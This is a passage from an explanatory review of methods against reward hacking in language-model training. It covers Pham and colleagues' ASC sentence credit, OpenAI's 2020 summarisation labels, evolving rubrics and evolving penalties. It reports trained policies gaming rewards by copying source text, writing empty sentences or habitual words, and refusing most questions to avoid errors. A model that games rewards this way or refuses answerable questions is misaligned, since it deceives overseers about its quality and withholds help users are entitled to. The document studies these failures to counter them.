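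Pham and colleagues trained four models on a plain sentence reward, which gives each supported sentence 1 and each unsupported sentence 0, and measured copying on five question sets. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the model copied more after training. Scoring each sentence alone doesn't remove the support gap, so copying still increases the reward.

### Three tests for credit

ASC puts every sentence through three tests.

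1. Copying: the sentence counts as authored under the half-the-words rule.
2. Vacuity: the sentence needs more than the question to support it.
3. Support: the checker's probability p that the passages support the sentence is above a threshold κ, which the team set at 0.5.

A sentence that fails any test gets zero. One that passes all three gets

φ(p) = max(0, 1 − ln p ÷ ln κ)

With κ at 0.5, a sentence with p = 0.7 earns a credit of 0.49, one with p = 0.95 earns 0.93, and one with p = 1 earns 1. The credit rises with the checker's confidence, fastest just above the threshold, whereas a pass-or-fail credit would be the same for a sentence that barely passed as for one with p = 1.

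Scoring copied sentences at zero is severe, because an accurate quotation then earns no more than a false claim. The rationale is that a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source, so checking its support doesn't test whether the policy can write reliable sentences itself. The tests need no new model, and the only extra checking is one more checker call per authored sentence, for the vacuity test.

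### Comparing sentences with sentences

GRPO's single advantage per answer can't separate the good parts from the bad, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out formally. ASC pools the sentences from all the answers to a question and compares them with each other:

advantage = (sentence's credit − mean credit of all sentences in the group) ÷ standard deviation of those credits

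Every token in a sentence gets that sentence's advantage. The rest of GRPO, including the KL penalty, stays the same.

Suppose the policy writes two three-sentence answers to the resident's question about the footbridge. The checker rejects only the claim about June. It gives the May date a probability of 1, but gives the sentence about the cause only 0.71, for a credit of about 0.5. The table compares the advantages under ASC, the plain sentence reward and ordinary GRPO.

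| Sentence | Credit | ASC | Sentence reward | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A: the notice's opening sentence, pasted | 0 | −0.65 | +0.45 | +1 |
| Answer A: "You should be able to cross again from about 19 May." | 1 | +1.96 | +0.45 | +1 |
| Answer A: "The bridge is closed at the moment." | 0 | −0.65 | +0.45 | +1 |
| Answer B: "Corrosion in the cables is what forced the closure." | 0.5 | +0.65 | +0.45 | −1 |
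| Answer B: "The bridge first opened in 1934." (pasted) | 0 | −0.65 | +0.45 | −1 |
| Answer B: "It will reopen in June." | 0 | −0.65 | −2.24 | −1 |

The mean credit is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.38, which gives the advantages in the ASC column. Only the two useful sentences have positive advantages there. The plain sentence reward penalizes the false date but reinforces both pasted sentences and the empty one. GRPO reinforces every sentence in answer A and penalizes the correct explanation in answer B because that answer also contains the sentence about June.

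A copied sentence always gets a lower advantage than any sentence in its group that earns credit. ASC subtracts the same mean from every credit in the group and divides by the same positive number, which preserves the order of the credits. Copied, vacuous and unsupported sentences all get zero credit, the lowest possible, so they share the lowest advantage in the group. That advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit. If none does, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about copying from that group.

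Under ASC, deleting a weak sentence doesn't help the others either. Dropping the June sentence raises the group's mean credit, and the advantage of the May sentence falls from 1.96 to 1.75. Under GRPO, the same deletion would raise answer B's reward to 1 and its advantage from −1 to 0.

To test whether comparing sentences gives a better signal, Pham and colleagues calculated sentence-level and answer-level advantages for 21,970 authored sentences and compared them with reliability verdicts from a checker they hadn't used in training. The sentence-level advantages correlated more strongly with the verdicts (0.21) than the answer-level ones did (0.07), though both correlations are weak.

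Judging each sentence alone gives it no credit for setting up the next one. *SD-GRPO* (2026) scores segments of text separately in models that write about images. It found that when the segments depended on each other, a blend of segment and whole-answer advantages worked better than either alone. A similar blend might suit long explanations, but it would bring back some of GRPO's reward for sentences that merely appear in good answers.

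### Fewer errors and more sentences

The team trained every method on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, with the same checker and KL penalty, and kept ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA for testing. ASC lowered the authored error rate in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 38%. The policies also wrote more supported sentences of their own in every combination, by a median of 46%. Errors fell slightly more on the three unseen question sets than on the two used in training.

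Each cell in the table gives the authored error rate and then the number of supported authored sentences per answer, both averaged over the five question sets.

| Model | Starting model | KL penalty | KL and copy penalties | Sentence reward | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% / 2.2 | 3.9% / 2.0 | 0.9% / 1.2 | 3.1% / 2.2 | 2.9% / 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% / 2.2 | 3.1% / 1.6 | 6.4% / 2.3 | 4.5% / 2.4 | 5.4% / 3.0 |
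| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% / 1.1 | 12.5% / 1.1 | 12.2% / 1.4 | 10.7% / 1.0 | 10.9% / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% / 0.9 | 16.7% / 0.9 | 16.7% / 1.2 | 14.7% / 0.9 | 16.1% / 1.6 |

ASC doesn't have the lowest average error rate on any of the four models. On Qwen3.5-4B, the policy trained with the KL penalty alone had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 5.4% for ASC. But it refused 43.9% of questions, up from 5.3% before training, and wrote about half as many supported sentences as the ASC policy. On Qwen3.5-9B, the policy trained with the copy penalty had an error rate of 0.9% but refused 79.7% of questions.

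The results are closer on the two Llama models, which made slightly fewer errors when trained with the sentence reward than with ASC. Their main shortcut under the sentence reward was to copy more. The copy share rose from 38.0% to 42.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 49.8% on Llama-3.2-3B, while ASC lowered it to about 25% on both.

How well ASC compares with its rivals therefore depends partly on how much extra copying a developer will tolerate. With the team's limit of 3 percentage points, in 18 of the 20 combinations ASC has the lowest error rate among the policies that take no shortcut. With a limit of 10 points, this falls to 8 combinations, mostly because the limit no longer disqualifies the sentence reward. A comparison without any limit is more favorable to ASC. In 19 combinations, no rival has both a lower error rate and at least as many supported authored sentences.

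Both measures leave out copied sentences, which favors a method that trains the policy to write its own. But even with copied sentences counted, a separate checker rejected a smaller share of the trained policy's sentences than of the starting model's in 18 of the 20 combinations, and the increases in the other two were small enough to be chance. The policies also didn't refuse more or write more empty sentences. On Qwen3.5-9B, refusals fell from 4.9% to 0.2%, and the share of empty sentences fell from 27.9% to 13.3%.

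### What people and judges thought of the answers

The two human annotators confirmed the drop in errors without relying on any checker. For Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, they found 24.8% of the ASC policy's sentences unsupported, against 33.2% of the starting model's. Chance would produce a difference this large about once in a hundred such tests. The improvement is a quarter, though, while Gemma-4-31B, the language model that supplied the error rates, puts it at 38% for the same model and question set. (The annotators read one sentence per answer, so the two figures don't cover quite the same text.)

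The evidence that readers prefer the ASC answers is weaker. In 75 comparisons with the starting model, the annotators preferred the ASC answer 22 times and the starting model's 12 times, with 41 ties. If they had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight. In comparisons with the KL-penalty policy, they preferred the ASC answer 28 times and the other answer 14 times, which is harder to attribute to chance.

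In comparisons judged by language models, ASC did about as well as the starting model. It won 51.0% of comparisons with Gemma as the judge and 49.1% with Mistral-Small, counting ties as half a win. It clearly beat the two penalties, but its margin over the sentence reward was only about one point. After the researchers adjusted Gemma's verdicts for length, ASC won 48.9% against the starting model and 49.2% against the sentence reward. They argue that this adjustment is unfair to ASC because its extra length comes from extra supported sentences. That is reasonable, but it also means that the lower error rate itself did little to improve ASC's results with the judges.

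Unlike the penalties, ASC doesn't harm answer quality. A developer who doesn't mind slightly more copying could get similar judge ratings from the simpler sentence reward.

### Which parts of the method matter

The team removed or changed one part at a time on Qwen3.5-9B, except in the last row, where it changed several at once. The figures are averages over the five question sets.

| Version | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences | Copy share | Vacuous share |
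|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| No copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| No vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| Pass-or-fail credit | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |
| One advantage per answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% |

The copy test limited copying as intended; without it, the copy share rose above the starting model's 28.1%. The error rate was slightly lower without the test, which fits the idea that a policy can avoid mistakes by copying the harder sentences. The vacuity test had its largest effect on ExpertQA, where removing it raised the error rate from 3.7% to 7.5%. The paper doesn't explain why a test for empty sentences would make the other sentences more accurate, and the reason isn't obvious.

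With one advantage per answer, the policy wrote the largest number of supported sentences but made more errors. This version added up the credits in an answer, so each extra supported sentence raised the reward and an unsupported one did not lower it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also adds up an answer's correct claims, but subtracts a small fixed amount for every claim, which discourages padding.

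The smaller differences in the table could come from variation between training runs. The full method's two runs had average error rates of about 3.1% and 2.7%, and most of the altered versions had only one run. The changes in copying and emptiness are much too large to be explained by this variation, but the advantage of graded over pass-or-fail credit is only 0.6 points.

### Does the policy learn to beat the copy test?

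Pham and colleagues found no sign that the policy had learned to copy just below the 50% threshold. Copy shares were between 40% and 50% for 9.2% of the ASC policy's authored sentences, compared with 11.3% of the starting model's. When they lowered the threshold to 40%, the ASC policies still had a smaller share of copied sentences than their starting models in every combination.

Near-copies, the close paraphrases that the copy test misses, also became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations. The typical authored sentence stayed about as close to its source as before. To rule out that errors fell because the policy stayed closer to the passages, the team sorted sentences into three groups by similarity and compared error rates within each group. ASC had the lower error rate in 58 of 60 comparisons.

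These checks make large-scale cheating unlikely, but they don't show that an authored sentence contains much of the policy's own work. The question about Linux that the copy-penalty policy refused to answer is an example. A passage describes Linux as "very much like UNIX" and says it has become very popular over the last several years. The starting model repeated most of this in a 21-word sentence, which counts as copied because 11 of the words fall in matches of five or more words. The ASC policy wrote "very similar to UNIX" and changed "popular" to "popularity". Only 10 of its sentence's 21 words fall in matches, so the sentence counts as authored and can earn full credit.

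That change does not help the reader. ASC rewards new wording, which only sometimes means that the policy has combined facts or worked something out. Someone who needs the policy to calculate the footbridge's reopening date should test that directly.

### Refusals and other limits

ASC discourages refusals even when they are right. A refusal such as "The notice does not answer the question" earns no credit if the checker finds it unsupported or vacuous, so it gets the lowest advantage in its group whenever another sentence earns credit. After training, the policies answered most of the questions that their starting models had correctly refused. On those questions, Gemma rated ASC's answer above the refusal in only 32.3% of 181 comparisons. The team suggests adding a separate objective that rewards justified refusals, but hasn't tested one with ASC.

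The method is also wrong for applications that need exact quotation, and it would undo the copying that Long and colleagues deliberately train. An assistant that must quote in some answers and use its own words in others would need to turn off the copy test for prompts that call for quotation.

ASC depends on the accuracy of its support checker. A checker that can't verify the footbridge arithmetic will still reject the correct date, and ASC can't fix this without a better checker.

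The preprint tested no models larger than nine billion parameters. ASC had two training runs on Qwen3.5-9B, three on Qwen3.5-4B and one on each Llama model, and every run had a lower authored error rate than its starting model on every question set. The rival methods had one run each, so their exact ranking is less certain. A run on a nine-billion-parameter model took about three and a half hours on eight H100 GPUs, so replication is feasible for many research groups.

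## Changing the judge: labels, rubrics and training data

Penalties and sentence-level credit leave the judge as it is, but a developer can also change the labels it learns from, the criteria it applies or the examples in its training data. OpenAI changed the labels first, soon after its 2019 summarisers learned to copy.

### What OpenAI changed in 2020

In 2019, labels arrived continuously, which made quality control difficult. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected them in large batches, which leaves time to look at the labels before a policy learns from them. They retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, trained new policies against it, and included some of those policies' summaries in later batches.

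The researchers also managed the labellers much more closely. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. After that, 10% to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers with each other. In most batches they repeated a standard comparison between a supervised model and the human reference summaries to check whether the labellers' standards were drifting, and found that they stayed about the same.

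Two details should have discouraged labellers from picking whichever summary matched the text, the shortcut suspected in 2019. Labellers earned an hourly wage however many comparisons they finished, so they gained little by rushing. Before comparing two summaries, they also wrote down what they took them to mean without seeing the original post, so they couldn't yet match sentences against it. The instructions still didn't penalise copying, at least in the excerpt that the paper prints. They asked for a summary in the same style as the post, which might even favour the post's own wording.

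Labellers and researchers now agreed on 77% of choices between two summaries, while pairs of researchers agreed on 73% (guessing would give 50%). In 2019, when people chose among four summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 38% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, according to the appendix. Labellers had therefore gone from agreeing with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other to agreeing about as often. The 77% was measured on summaries by a supervised model, so it may not reflect a shortcut that only matters once a policy exploits it. But agreement was 73% on the comparisons behind the main results, which included summaries by the trained policies.

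### Did the new policies copy less?

To measure copying, Stiennon and colleagues found the longest series of a summary's two-word sequences that also appears, in the same order, in the source. The table gives the length of that series as a share of all the summary's two-word sequences.

| Model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, supervised | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 64.8% |
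| 6.7 billion parameters, supervised | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 46.0% | 51.2% |

Reinforcement learning made the smaller model copy slightly more and the larger one slightly less. Neither model collapsed into copying as the 2019 policy did. On Reddit, that policy copied 71% of its sentences whole, so it would probably score around 70% or higher on this measure.

Too much else changed to credit the new labels. The new models were larger, and they never trained on news, where copying had been worst. They also started from a supervised summariser, whereas the main 2019 policy started from plain GPT-2. That difference alone could explain the Reddit result. When a 2019 policy started from a supervised model, only 6.0% of its sentences on Reddit were whole copies, even though the labels came from the old process.

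### What the new labellers preferred

The labels are better evidence because they don't depend on where the policy started. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries from the same model and counted how often people, or the reward model, chose the one that copied more. A judge with no preference about copying would choose it 50% of the time.

| Summaries from | Labellers chose the one that copied more | The larger reward model did |
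|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model, Reddit | 58.0% | 55.5% |
| 6.7B supervised model, Reddit | 56.4% | 58.0% |
| 6.7B trained policy, Reddit | 52.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.7B supervised model, news | 49.6% | 51.7% |

The labellers still slightly preferred copying on Reddit, and the reward model learned the same preference. But the researchers' preference was at least as strong. They chose the summary that copied more in 62.3% of pairs from the smallest model, so laziness is unlikely to explain the labellers' choices. A weak summariser makes more mistakes when it rewords, so the summary that copies more is often better. The preference may also fade as the model improves, though the drop from 56.4% to 52.7% is small and could be chance.

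These pairs are of little use for studying extreme copying, because two summaries from one model usually copy similar amounts, so the team also tested the reward models on artificial pairs. The larger reward model preferred the human summary to the post's first three sentences in 56.4% of cases, and the smaller one did in 63.0%. In 2019, labellers had preferred the first three sentences on 97% of Reddit posts. The later posts had longer reference summaries, which accounts for some of the change, but probably not all of it.

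Another test swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which made it false but kept nearly all its words. The larger reward model chose the original summary 97.4% of the time, so it wasn't just counting words shared with the source.

The paper says that its models weren't merely optimising length or copying, but its evidence is stronger for length than for copying. The team fitted a statistical model that predicts the winner of a comparison from which systems wrote the summaries and how long they were. With lengths equalised, people's preference for the 6.7B policy over the human summaries fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. For copying, the team reported only agreement rates like those in the table. Adding each summary's copy share to the same statistical model would be easy and would show how much of a policy's win rate depends on copying.

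Better labels didn't make the reward model safe to optimise without limit. When the team weakened the KL penalty enough, the reward kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less and less. The resulting text is odd but not copied. The summaries of two unrelated posts, one about taking up gymnastics and the other about a replacement at work who watches Netflix all day, both include the phrase "stubbornly postponees".

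All this was expensive. The training labels took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and a good deal of the researchers' time as well.

### Rubrics that change during training

A developer who uses a rubric can change the judge much faster, by rewriting the criteria while the policy trains. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) did this in *DR Tulu* for an eight-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes long answers with citations.

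Their system has an obvious incentive to copy. Part of the reward in some stages of training is for citations. A judge rates how well the cited text supports each claim (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether it is relevant (1 or 0), and the system combines the two into one score per claim:

claim score = 2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance)

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that point to real retrieved text

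If the policy pastes a sentence from the council notice and cites it, every part of the reward is 1, and so is the total. Suppose it instead writes that the bridge should reopen around 19 May, and the judge finds this only partly supported because the notice doesn't give the date. The claim score is then 0.67 and the reward 0.8, so the support gap returns.

The changing rubric is meant to counter exploits like this. It works as follows.

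1. Before training, the system searches for each question, and a language model writes an initial set of criteria from the results. These stay for the whole run.
2. During training, the policy writes eight answers to the question.
3. The rubric writer reads the question, the answers, the text that the policy retrieved and the existing criteria. It can then propose a few new criteria, positive ones for strengths and negative ones for faults.
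4. A judge scores each answer on each criterion, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. The system drops any added criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by standard deviation and keeps the top five.

A rubric penalizes a fault by giving it a negative weight. Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria with a weight of 1 each and one for copying with a weight of −1. An answer that meets two of the positive criteria scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, if it's in the policy's own words, and 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33, if it's pasted. That difference outweighs the citation reward in the example above, if the two rewards count equally.

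### Would a changing rubric catch copying?

Shao and colleagues give word-for-word copying of retrieved text, done to raise citation precision, as an example of a behaviour that negative criteria can identify and suppress. They don't report how much the model copied before or after training, so there is no evidence that copying decreased.

They demonstrate the idea on a different fault, irrelevant Python code in some of the answers. In a small experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey paper, starting with one criterion. When the rubric could change, it gained negative criteria about code, and code became rarer than in a run with the fixed criterion. The experiment covers only one question and one run of each kind, and code in a survey is much easier to notice than a sentence copied from a document.

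Catching copied text would be harder for the system as described. The rubric writer is given the retrieved text, but the judge's prompt contains only the question, the answer and the criterion. Unless the criterion quoted the copied passage, the judge could only infer copying from the answer's style. A developer could easily fix this by having a program measure how much of the answer is copied and supply the verdict.

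The system favors criteria whose scores vary more across the answers in a group. If four of the eight answers copy and the judge marks them correctly, the copying criterion has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible. If only one copies, the standard deviation is 0.33, and five other criteria could easily displace it. If all eight copy, it is zero and the system drops the criterion, though GRPO couldn't have learned anything from it in that group anyway. The method should therefore work best when copying is already common but not yet universal, and waiting until nearly every answer is pasted is too late.

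Each question also has its own criteria. This helps in judging copying, because pasting can be right for one question and wrong for another. But a criterion discovered on one question isn't applied to the others, and the run went through its questions only about 14 times in 4,000 steps. The rubric writer therefore has to identify the same exploit repeatedly.

The initial criteria could even encourage copying. The rubric writer bases them on retrieved passages, so a policy that finds and pastes the same passages may meet many of them. A language model classed 56% of these criteria as stating a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 22% of criteria written without a search. Such specific criteria should reduce loose matching, but a policy can still meet them by pasting the facts.

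On a benchmark of scientific questions, the policy's citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% during reinforcement learning. Either more careful citing or more copying would produce that increase. The model, data and code are public, so anyone could measure how much text the policy copied before and after training. Even if it copied little, that wouldn't prove that the negative criteria worked, because the team switched off the citation reward between steps 650 and 3,350, which removed much of the incentive to paste.

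The team showed that changing the rubric raised benchmark scores by up to two points over keeping the initial criteria alone. They also contrast their method with *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025), which writes new criteria by comparing pairs of answers, without outside documents. Such a comparison could reveal that one answer is stilted or misses the question, but not that it was copied, unless the source was in the prompt.

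Hiding some criteria at random at each step wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to copy. If a pasted answer meets two of three equally weighted criteria, and the judge scores it on two chosen at random, its average score is still two thirds.

### Penalties that follow the policy

A developer can add criteria to a preference reward model, which has none of its own to rewrite. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model's score and subtracts 0.5 for each listed fault that a judge finds in the answer. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for recurring faults that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time, and only for a fault it finds in answers to at least two different prompts. The system retires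 a penalty once the policy stops triggering it.

The experiments covered counselling replies and short stories, and used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality. The final figures are averages over checkpoints from the last quarter of training.

| Training | Counselling benchmark, best / end | Writing benchmark, best / end |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 / 3.39 | 58.9 / 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 / 3.84 | 62.1 / 60.8 |

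With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell back. With penalties, the reward ended lower and the benchmark scores ended higher. Outsiders can't repeat the counselling test because it used private conversations and a company's own reward model, but the story test used prompts and a reward model from an existing benchmark.

The exploits were mostly habits of wording and content. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic". Over 90% of these counselling replies had at least one of the 20 faults the method had identified, and they averaged more than four faults each, compared with fewer than two with penalties.

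This method could work well against copying from a document, if the model looking for faults and the judge can both see the document. The penalties apply to every prompt, so the system would need to detect the habit only once. But a blanket penalty would also apply when the assistant quotes the notice because the resident asked for its exact words, so the description of the fault would need an exception for such requests.

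The penalties could also change as the policy moves from one exploit to the next. When Pham and colleagues penalized copied words, their policy switched to refusals and empty sentences, which the fixed penalty didn't cover. A system that checks the answers every few steps might detect the refusals and add a penalty for the unjustified ones. Nobody seems to have tried this with a faithfulness reward.

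Baldo and colleagues look for habits that recur across prompts. Their method would detect a policy that answered every request with the same famous poem, but it would probably miss one that recited a different poem from memory each time, because stanzas from different poems have no wording in common.

### Training the judge on balanced examples

Baldo and colleagues tried the simpler approach of teaching the reward model about exploits directly. They retrained it on the faults their method had found, but the policy still hacked it, and the changing penalties still helped with the retrained model. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues patched a judge against one exploit, another soon replaced it.

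For copying, a developer could go after the cause, which is that overlap and accuracy go together in the training data. The obvious remedy is to train the reward model on pairs in which both answers copy equally. But a little algebra shows why that isn't enough. Suppose the reward model's score is the answer's quality plus b times its copy share, where b is the unwanted preference. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores:

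gap = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (copy share of A − copy share of B)

When the copy shares are equal, the last term is zero for any value of b. Training on such pairs stops the preference from growing, but it can't correct a preference the model already had.

The training data therefore also need pairs in which the answer that copies more loses about as often as it wins. Summaries with swapped roles would work well as the losing answers, since they keep the source's words but get the facts wrong. Accurate paraphrases could be the winning answers. Stiennon and colleagues used swapped roles only as a test, but a developer could train on some of these summaries and keep others for testing.

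The same researchers also asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the improved version. The model preferred it almost as often as people did when the edit made the summary longer, but less often than people did when the edit made it shorter, which revealed a bias towards length. Sorting the edits by whether they added or removed copied wording would reveal any bias towards copying.

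Nobody appears to have published results from training a policy against a reward model trained on data balanced like this. Durmus and colleagues came closest by training a checker to ignore density, but they didn't train a policy against it.

Even perfect balance would fix only the judge's mistakes about overlap, and copied sentences would still have the advantage of being true more often. Requiring the judge to quote its evidence before accepting a sentence would also leave copying with an advantage. It might stop the judge from accepting claims it can't support, but copied sentences are the easiest to find quotations for. The reopening date is among the hardest claims to support, because it requires two quotations and a calculation.

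To make pasting pay less, the judge needs a criterion that pasted text can't meet, such as the reopening date in the footbridge rubric.
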